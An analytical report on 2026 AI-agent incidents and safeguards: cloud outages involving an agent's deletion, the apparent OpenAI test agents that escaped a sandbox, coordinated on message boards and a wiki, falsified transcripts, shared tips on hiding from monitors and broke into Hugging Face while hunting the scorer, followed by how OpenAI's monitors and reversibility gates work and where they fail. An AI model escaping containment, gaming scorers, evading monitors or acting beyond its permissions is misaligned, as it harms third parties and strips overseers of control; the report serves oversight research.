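Joe Vaccaro, an executive at the networking company Cisco, is more pessimistic in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026). He argues that both processes were working correctly, that the failure lay entirely in the timing between them, and that nobody could have seen it from inside either one. He expects more such outages as companies give many AI agents control of the same systems. He is right that neither Enactor's log alone would have revealed the problem. But AWS describes the race condition as a defect, and a clean-up that deletes a plan in use is not working correctly.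 The DNS record that both processes were changing contained the missing information, so a check there could have caught the problem without a view of the whole system.

Monitoring of the dependent services showed many symptoms but gave little indication of the cause. ThousandEyes found data loss at the edge of AWS's network from 11:49 PM, one minute after the record emptied. By 12:55 AM that loss had cleared, and connections were timing out instead. Later, some servers returned only errors indicating that they were unavailable. A network fault or an overload could have caused any of these symptoms.

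Having the data also didn't guarantee an alert. In its first notice, published the same day, ThousandEyes dated the trouble from 12:55 AM and said there had been no accompanying network events. It reported the earlier data loss only in its fuller analysis four days later.

AWS's first public notice came at 12:11 AM and mentioned only higher error rates and delays across multiple services, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). AWS's engineers traced these to DynamoDB's DNS record by 12:38 AM, or by 12:26 AM in the account Amazon gave that day. Finding that cause took about 40 to 50 minutes, even though AWS's teams started investigating immediately. AWS took longer to notice the load balancer fault. Errors began at 5:30 AM, and its monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM.

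A customer relying on its own monitoring could also conclude too early that the outage was over. UNC Chapel Hill's status page, *Major AWS Outage (US-East)* (2025), marked the incident as resolved at 4:39 AM Pacific time. The university's services may well have been working by then, but AWS's engineers were still restarting the machines that managed EC2's leases.

The December outage would have produced very different warning signs. A request to delete a live service's environment is clearly dangerous, and a rule requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the deletion without any analysis of timing. Monitoring other services would have revealed little, since nothing else at AWS failed.

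### Did the actor make a difference?

Both outages began when software deleted something that a live service was using. The Kiro outage lasted 13 hours, according to the press account, and affected one service in one region. Amazon says the DynamoDB outage lasted fourteen and a half hours, and it affected 142 services. Much of the difference in reach comes from how many services depended on what was deleted. A program that looks up DynamoDB and gets an empty answer fails in the same way whether an agent, a script or an engineer emptied the record, so EC2's leases would have expired just as quickly if Kiro had deleted it.

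However, knowing which service a change affects is not enough to predict the harm, which also depends on what the service does after the change. A service that returns wrong answers may spread the harm further than one that returns none. When Cost Explorer went down in December, no customer asked why, according to Amazon. It failed again in July 2026, when a pricing error produced wrong estimates of customers' bills. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) reports estimates of up to $2.5 trillion, including one of $2.5 billion for a user who had run up 19 cents in charges.

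Two cases are too few to show whether agents cause outages more often than people do. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, and it sells Kiro to customers. The two outages also became public for different reasons. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an event has broad and significant impact, as the October outage did. The December outage became public because employees told a newspaper about an AI agent. If an engineer had caused the same outage by hand, it would probably have stayed in an internal report.

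Counting large outages would not settle the matter either. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* cites a tracker that lists 18 major outages at four cloud companies between January and November 10, 2026, with causes including failed cooling and lightning. A fair comparison would require counting the changes that agents and engineers each made to similar systems with similar permissions, and how many of those changes caused an outage. Amazon could attempt this with its internal records, but it would have to decide how to count cases like the one on its retail site in March 2026. By Amazon's account, an engineer there followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page.

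The actor and the place of a change are connected. Kiro could delete the Cost Explorer environment because it had the permissions of an engineer whose role was too broad. With a role that covered DynamoDB's DNS records, it could have done far more damage. Amazon cites the misconfigured role as a reason not to blame the agent, but that role also determined which systems a bad decision by the agent could affect.

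## How thousands of small agent actions became the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, though nobody had instructed them to. The intrusion took hundreds of agents several days, unlike the damage at PocketOS, which one agent did with a single call. People at OpenAI had noticed some of what led up to the intrusion as early as May.

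The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. A version of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards played a smaller part.

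### 1,200 agents and 17,600 actions

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and intended each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents used a shared internal service as an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

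Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could redact non-public information. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The message count is still fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the message board. The attacker count is less certain because it depends on judging what each agent was doing, and the investigators left much of that to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

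Hugging Face's own reconstruction of the attack, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peak at 7,677 on Saturday, July 11. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems that day. The 4,914 actions of July 9 and 10, more than a quarter of the total, therefore came before the breach, when Hugging Face had little chance of recognising them as part of an attack.

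The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download.

### From a missing file to an attack

On May 12, an agent in a training run posted the first message on the board. It needed a file it couldn't access, so it asked any other agent that had the file to upload it. The agent had no permission to contact others, so a reviewer might have found the message odd, but hardly dangerous.

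By July, agents were using a new message board to look for ways around tasks they couldn't solve. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw the agent has to exploit isn't exploitable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

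Hugging Face concluded from the attackers' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). To Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' written reasoning, the attack seemed instead to be mainly a search for clues about the automatic scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and breaking into another company did not improve their score.

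Wijk and colleagues had the better evidence of motive, because the data theft fits either one. The motive hardly mattered to Hugging Face during the attack, but it matters to a developer trying to prevent another. A developer who misjudges it might restrict access to the answer keys and leave the agents with just as much reason to look for the scorer.

The board let agents divide the work. One found login credentials and posted them, others used them, and agents that started later picked up where earlier ones had stopped. Messages could also change what an agent did next. One agent wrote that its task did not cover Hugging Face's systems, and it paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent went ahead, treating the message as authorisation. A monitor that saw only that agent's run up to the pause would have had good reason not to flag it.

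Running commands on another company's servers without permission is harmful by itself, unlike the steps in a click farm, which each look innocent. Some agents described it that way in their reasoning and refused to take part. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, a second model can review risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI had not switched this reviewer on for the test. When OpenAI later tried it on a set of runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Had it been on, it might have stopped many of the small steps that made up the attack.

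### Who noticed, and what they did

In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. No one else observed the behaviour this directly until late July. OpenAI has not said which team it was or whom it told. The leaders who dealt with the next serious incident, in early July, did not know the board existed. OpenAI has since started to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which suggests that in May it had no clear rule for alarming behaviour that had not yet caused damage.

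On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. In this case, OpenAI noticed the warning but failed to act on it.

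OpenAI gives no reason for the decision. The responders may have mistaken the alert for normal test activity, since agents in a hacking test are expected to scan networks. They also seem not to have discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the day before.

**July 4 and 5.** The agents' heavy traffic crashed that service. Responders investigated the outage, found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. They acted quickly this time, but treated the break-in as a security hole in one product. The rebuilt service went online on July 6, and the tests resumed on July 7. As a side effect, the rebuild wiped the message board, but by July 8 the agents had a new one and were on the internet again.

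**July 11 to 13.** Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that separates real signals from the daily noise in its security data. The system flagged the attack by correlating several signals, since no single alert revealed it. The agents got into production on Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday. Afterwards it changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

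Hugging Face could act because it controlled the servers, but it didn't know whose agents these were. Its analysts first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the events in hours rather than days. A filter given the purpose of the requests might have let the investigators through, though an attacker could also claim to be investigating.

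Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, was for unusual use of credentials on its own systems, which agents were now attacking as well. At first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

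OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the agents to the break-in on July 20, nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left with an outside storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and said its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Until then, neither company knew that OpenAI's records of the agents and Hugging Face's records of the damage concerned the same incident.

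On August 26, OpenAI published two accounts of these warnings. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and the public summary says they "should have". "Should have" is more accurate, at least for June 27, when the people on call knew that agents in the test were communicating and moving through the network.

### The German wiki and the UK institute's tests

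OpenAI's agents had also been exchanging messages outside the company on DseWiki, a mostly dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. Nolan reports that agents used it for about two months to share tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 agent edits.

Editing a wiki page is an ordinary action, but thousands of edits on a site that hardly anyone uses are conspicuous. The wiki's moderators could tell that something was wrong without needing to see the agents' reasoning. In June they began deleting the pages, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

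The moderators could delete pages but could not switch off the agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but this was weak evidence of a connection because anyone can choose such a name. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI, and the Nightingale researchers infer that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September, and did not say when it had first learned of the activity. If the moderators' complaint had reached the right people at OpenAI in June, it would have been another warning before the Hugging Face attack.

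The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was in a much stronger position when it had its own incident, which OpenAI (2026) described on August 4. The institute had asked agents to break into simulated networks and had given them internet access so that they could download tools. The tests began on July 25. On July 28, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the tests, isolated the machines, and had the activity under control within about an hour.

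The institute later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Seventeen involved models from another developer, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services.

Unusual transfers, like the network scanning of June 27, don't show what the agents are trying to do. The institute stopped the test anyway. It told OpenAI about the incident six days later, on August 3, so it probably stopped the test well before staff fully understood what had happened. Stopping a test does little harm beyond wasting some computing time and causing a delay, so even a vague signal can justify it. Railway could not block its customers' deletions on such vague signals without breaking their overnight scripts.

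Better procedures don't explain the whole difference. By July 28, everyone running such tests had read about Hugging Face, an example that the OpenAI staff on call in June didn't have. The institute's alert may also have come as much as three days after the first unwanted action, so its success lay mostly in the response.

### OpenAI's monitoring since the incident

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. On October 29 it described a much larger system, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains layer by layer.

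The layer that takes the least compute uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

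That random sample is far more useful against repeated behaviour than against a single act. If the probes can't detect some kind of misbehaviour and it happens once, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If it happens 90 times and OpenAI samples each instance independently, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or about 99%. Random sampling would very probably have included some of the 700 attacking agents, but it would probably have missed the one agent at PocketOS.

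Next, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For training runs of its most advanced models and its internal use of Codex, OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to this reviewer. In these cases, the reviewer checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. Because turns can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. The reviewer judges work after the agent has done it, so it can't block an action beforehand.

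If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent can read the monitored agent's whole transcript, run code to examine the evidence, and look up what the evaluation is for. Being able to look up the purpose might have helped on June 27, when someone had to decide how much hacking was normal in a hacking test. One kind of investigator looks for security problems that need someone to step in, such as an escape, and another looks for behaviour that researchers should study. Diario TI adds that, for sensitive work, a further automated step compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. In May and June, different people at OpenAI held the transcripts and the network logs.

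In June, the run continued because nobody thought they had to stop it. In August, OpenAI announced a rule that may matter more than any of the new software. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

As OpenAI has described it, most of this system follows one agent at a time. That would have been enough in July, because the agents wrote openly about what they had found. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "There is a shared message board". Agents that coordinated without writing about it would be harder to catch, and someone might have to compare many runs to notice them.

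### Testing the monitors on the same incident

OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. According to The Tribune, they would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its responders time to interrupt the agents well before they reached outside services.

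The replay was worth doing because a failure would have been strong evidence against the monitors. A pass is weaker evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find. When it reviewed past training runs after the incident, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising these kinds of behaviour. If the monitors in the replay benefited from that work, the result may overstate how well they would catch the next incident, which may look different.

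Replaying one attack also doesn't measure how often a monitor raises false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would have passed too. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 200 and OpenAI launched 20,000 agents on a test, staff would have 100 false alerts to deal with from that test alone, and they might well start dismissing alerts.

It is also unclear which event OpenAI counted the 30 minutes from. Its timeline has agents reaching the public internet early on July 8, about 76 hours before they first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's production systems. An alert half an hour after they reached the internet would have come three days before the breach. "More than 30 hours" is consistent with three days, but it would be a strange understatement. More likely, OpenAI counted a later event as the escape, in which case the monitors took longer than 30 minutes to detect the first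 internet access.

Agents in recorded transcripts cannot react to a new monitor. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some small falsification. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and they might try other methods if they expected a monitor to be reading. Newer models may also reveal less. Nolan reports that OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, can reveal substantially less about misbehaviour. A reviewer that did well on the July transcripts could therefore do worse on Astra's.

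Most importantly, the replay ends with an alert, so it doesn't show whether responders would have stopped the agents. OpenAI received a real alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and the run continued. Those two weeks were ample time to stop the agents if the responders had decided to, and thirty hours would have been too.

A case from September is better evidence, because nobody knew the answer in advance. During a training run, a model used a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Every step worked, including the human response, which had failed in June. But this is one success, chosen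 and reported by the company that built the monitors, and it involved an escape to the internet, the kind of event the monitors should be best at catching.

Eighteen minutes would have been fast enough for Hugging Face, where the agents took days to get from their first internet access to the production servers, but far too slow for PocketOS, whose database was gone in nine seconds.

Outsiders have only begun to check OpenAI's monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in it as of July 21, before most of the expansion, and have not verified the company's fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will now assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run. Outsiders could run a stronger test than the replay by staging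 new incidents amid ordinary work, without telling the monitoring team what to look for, and counting both the misses and the false alarms.

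## How often agents' actions are irreversible in Anthropic's data

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy estimates how often agents take irreversible actions in ordinary work. About 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible. The PocketOS and Hugging Face cases can't be used to estimate this rate, since they made the news because something went wrong.

### How Anthropic rated the calls

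The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 calls made through the company's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call along with the agent's standing instructions and the conversation so far, then scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be working independently. The researchers relied on Claude's general judgement instead of setting fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging how dangerous any one action is.

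They then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. Moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Calls that hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary-looking software averaged 6.0 for risk. Anthropic believes many such calls came from security tests.

Average risk scores are a poor way to find rare disasters. If a cluster holds 999 software updates that score 3 for risk and one that scores 10 because it would wipe a hospital's records, the cluster's average is 3.007. The researchers also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so a deletion like the one at PocketOS might not appear on their map.

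Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These totals don't show how many of the irreversible calls came from agents with safeguards. The sample holds about 8,000 apparently irreversible calls and about 200,000 calls from agents with no apparent safeguard, so anywhere from none to all of the irreversible calls could have come from agents without one.

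### Why "irreversible" does not mean "harmful"

Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The sender can't take the email back, but usually has no reason to. A shop's agent that emails 500 order confirmations a day takes 500 irreversible actions, all of them useful if the details are right.

Reversible actions can also do great harm. AWS's engineers reversed the deletion of DynamoDB's address, but the outage still lasted more than fourteen hours. Reading a file changes nothing but may expose private information. The cluster for retrieving patients' medical records had an average risk score of 4.4, twice that of cryptocurrency trading. The 8,000 calls are therefore not a count of harmful actions, or even an upper limit on them.

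Whether an action is reversible can also depend on facts outside the conversation. The PocketOS agent's deletion request would have been reversible about a week later, after Railway extended its 48-hour delay to such requests. Unless the conversation mentioned that change, a model rating the request would have no basis for rating it differently on the two dates.

Small rating errors can greatly change the estimate because irreversible calls are so rare. If only 0.3% of calls were truly irreversible, and Claude recognised all of them but also mislabelled 0.5% of the rest as irreversible, the study would still have reported 0.8%. Missed irreversible calls would lower the figure. Anthropic checked the ratings against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from inspecting customers' calls by hand. Reversibility labels are unsettled for tools in general, too. In *Can You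 Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) found that their own draft labels differed from those derived from the tools' built-in annotations for 118 of 481 tools.

Some of the 8,000 actions may not have been real, because the ratings do not separate real work from evaluations. In an evaluation, for example, the customer who receives an email may not exist.

### From single calls to whole runs

An agent usually makes more than one call. If each call independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls has about a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992^100).

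The result depends heavily on the length of the run. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) cites a collection of 6,000 coding sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. The same formula gives 38% for a run of 59 calls and 98% for a run of 500.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, mainly because agents do different jobs. A coding agent whose edits can be undone through version control might make thousands of calls without an irreversible one, while a customer service agent might send an email in every run. Even within a run, the chance of an irreversible action changes from call to call, since a customer service agent usually looks up the order and drafts the reply before it sends anything.

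Agents can also do harm while recovering from an error. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents whose code failed after making only some of its intended changes. The agents rewrote the code and carried on. The paper estimates that 24.6% of these recoveries did harm that remained at the end of the run. In two thirds of the harmful cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. An agent that sends an email and then hits an error may send the email again, so one irreversible call makes a second more likely.

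To see how much this matters, take 1,000 runs of 100 calls each. At a rate of 0.8%, they contain 800 irreversible calls, which could fall in very different patterns:

| Pattern of the 800 irreversible calls | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 in each of 8 runs | 8 (0.8%) |
| 40 in each of 20 runs | 20 (2%) |
| Independent, with a 0.8% chance at every call | About 550 (55%) |
| One in each of 800 runs | 800 (80%) |

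Anthropic's researchers could not group calls on the public interface into runs, so their sample is compatible with every row. The 55% follows from one simple assumption, and the true share could be far lower or somewhat higher.

The pattern would matter in practice for a gate that asks a person to approve each irreversible call. The gate would send 800 requests in every case. In the last row, 800 runs would each produce one request, which someone might read with care. In the first row, eight runs would produce 100 requests each, and the people overseeing them would probably stop reading long before the end.

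Sampling individual calls also distorts the result, because long runs contribute more calls. If one coding run makes 200 calls, none of them irreversible, and one customer service run makes four calls, the last of which sends an email, then only one call in 204 (about 0.5%) is irreversible, but half of the runs contain an irreversible call. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in the real sample, so the 0.8% figure may be a poor guide to how often an agent that answers customers takes irreversible actions.

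### How closely people were watching

Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Anthropic's explanations are that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

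These percentages are probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates comments reads text written by people who are not supervising it. However, any reviews further downstream, which Anthropic cannot observe, would make the true figures higher.

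Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, which by default asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

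Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the evidence for active supervision is fairly weak. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns. The most common reason, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

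The comparison is also partly between different kinds of users. The data on automatic approval cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Interrupting an agent, like any late alert, suits work that someone can undo, and it requires the user to be watching. A user could easily look away during the longest turns. By January 2026, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes.

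Claude can also stop on its own. It paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 12% of the cases where it stopped, it was asking for a missing credential or other access, which is what the PocketOS agent should have done when its login details failed. But this figure covers only cases where Claude stopped, so it doesn't show how often an agent whose credential fails looks for another instead.

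### Newer figures from Anthropic and other sources

Agent use has grown since the February figures. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of OpenAI's Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Even if the share of irreversible calls stays at 0.8%, their number will rise as use grows.

The share of agents' actions that are irreversible may be rising. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents from many developers. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, grew from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of them support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Stein estimates usage from downloads and cannot observe whether an agent ever calls a downloaded tool, so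 the trend shows what agents are increasingly equipped to do and is only indirect evidence of what they do.

Human approval has meanwhile become less common in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in the earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Since August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used a classifier instead of a human approver. If Anthropic repeated its study today, it might find a similar share of calls with a safeguard but a smaller share with a human involved.

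Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for that, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is stronger evidence because it shows that the same people do object when they have something substantial to read.

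Anthropic has also measured harm more directly, by having a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. An action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may reflect differences in their work. Neither percentage applies to ordinary sessions, because the sample included only flagged ones.

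OpenAI has published a refusal rate for agent actions, which does not measure the same thing as the 0.8%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative set of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking permission. A second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven, or 0.07% of the total. The rate of irreversible actions could be much higher, because the reviewer can approve an irreversible action if the user clearly asked for it, and it does not review deletions inside the sandbox.

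Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that most problems with coding agents do no irreversible damage. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 90.5% of these episodes, the agent's actions wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage to a system. The count omits damage that developers never noticed, or that they fixed without complaining to the agent.

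The severity ratings were also the least reliable part of that study. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on severity in 71% of cases, and the model that rated the full set matched their final answer in only 64%. The raters judged damage after the event and could read the developer's complaint, whereas Claude had to rate each call in Anthropic's sample from what was known when the agent made it.

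## Tests of judging an action before it runs

Claude rated the calls in Anthropic's sample after they had run, but a gate has to judge a call beforehand. In 2026 several groups tested ways to do this. A program can pick out calls that are hard to undo by looking up the tool in a prepared list of descriptions, but users want most of those calls. A second model that compares the call with the user's instructions can interrupt much less often, but it lets some harmful calls through. The agent can also be left to stop by itself, but agents often fail to do so.

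### Sorting calls by what it takes to undo them

Waghmare and Sufi sort calls into five reversibility classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act | Listing the changes waiting to be committed in git |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Making a git commit |
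| R2, compensable | A further step, at a limited and known cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without explicit authorisation | Sending a message to an outsider |

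An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever made the call can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because Crane needed Railway's engineers to restore the data, so it would fall in R3. The same deletion through Railway's website, where customers could restore a volume for 48 hours, would arguably have been R1, at least until a rental firm noticed that its bookings were missing.

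The program assigns the classes without using a language model. It looks up the tool in a registry of 536 tools, applies rules about the details of the call, and assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise. A gate then requires a person's approval for anything from R2 upwards. The gate also tracks the session, so once the agent has read any data, a call that could send data out counts as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

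Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find where the gate would have paused. In some runs, the agent had followed instructions that an attacker had planted in the data it read. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of these runs, and the gate would have paused all 29. A simple rule of asking before every change would have caught 18. The gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

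The classes did not reduce the number of interruptions. In the harmless runs, the gate would have interrupted 1,904 of the 8,761 calls for approval, more than one in five. The simple rule would have interrupted 1,895.

The labels also depend heavily on judgement. Sufi rated 148 of the tools himself, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the registry's draft label on only 75. He chose a higher class for 67 of the others. The sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole registry, but they suggest that two careful people could easily build gates that pause at different calls.

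### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that, before a call runs, searches for operations that would undo or compensate for it. A person writes down beforehand how each tool's effects can be reversed, and at what cost. The program combines these entries with the current state of the database and looks for a complete sequence of reversing steps. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the sequence takes the score of its lowest-scoring step. The program refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80.

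A git commit has an exact inverse. The commit adds a snapshot of the prepared files to the project's history, and the soft reset command moves the history back one step without touching the files. When Waghmare and Sufi ran a commit and then a soft reset in an ordinary project, everything they measured returned to its starting state. In POLAR, a step with an exact inverse scores w, the person's confidence in that entry, so the commit would score 1 with full confidence.

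The agent can only compensate for a change of flights. It can move the passenger back to the original flight if seats remain, but someone has to pay the fare difference. Such a step scores w × (1 − loss), where w is the confidence and the loss reflects that cost. If the confidence is 0.9 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the gate allows the change. If the loss is 0.2, the score is 0.72, and the gate blocks it.

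One of the airline tools in the POLAR tests emails a certificate to a customer. This action scores 0 because nobody can undo the delivery, and the customer may already have read the email. A plan that changes a flight and then emails a certificate also scores 0, because a plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

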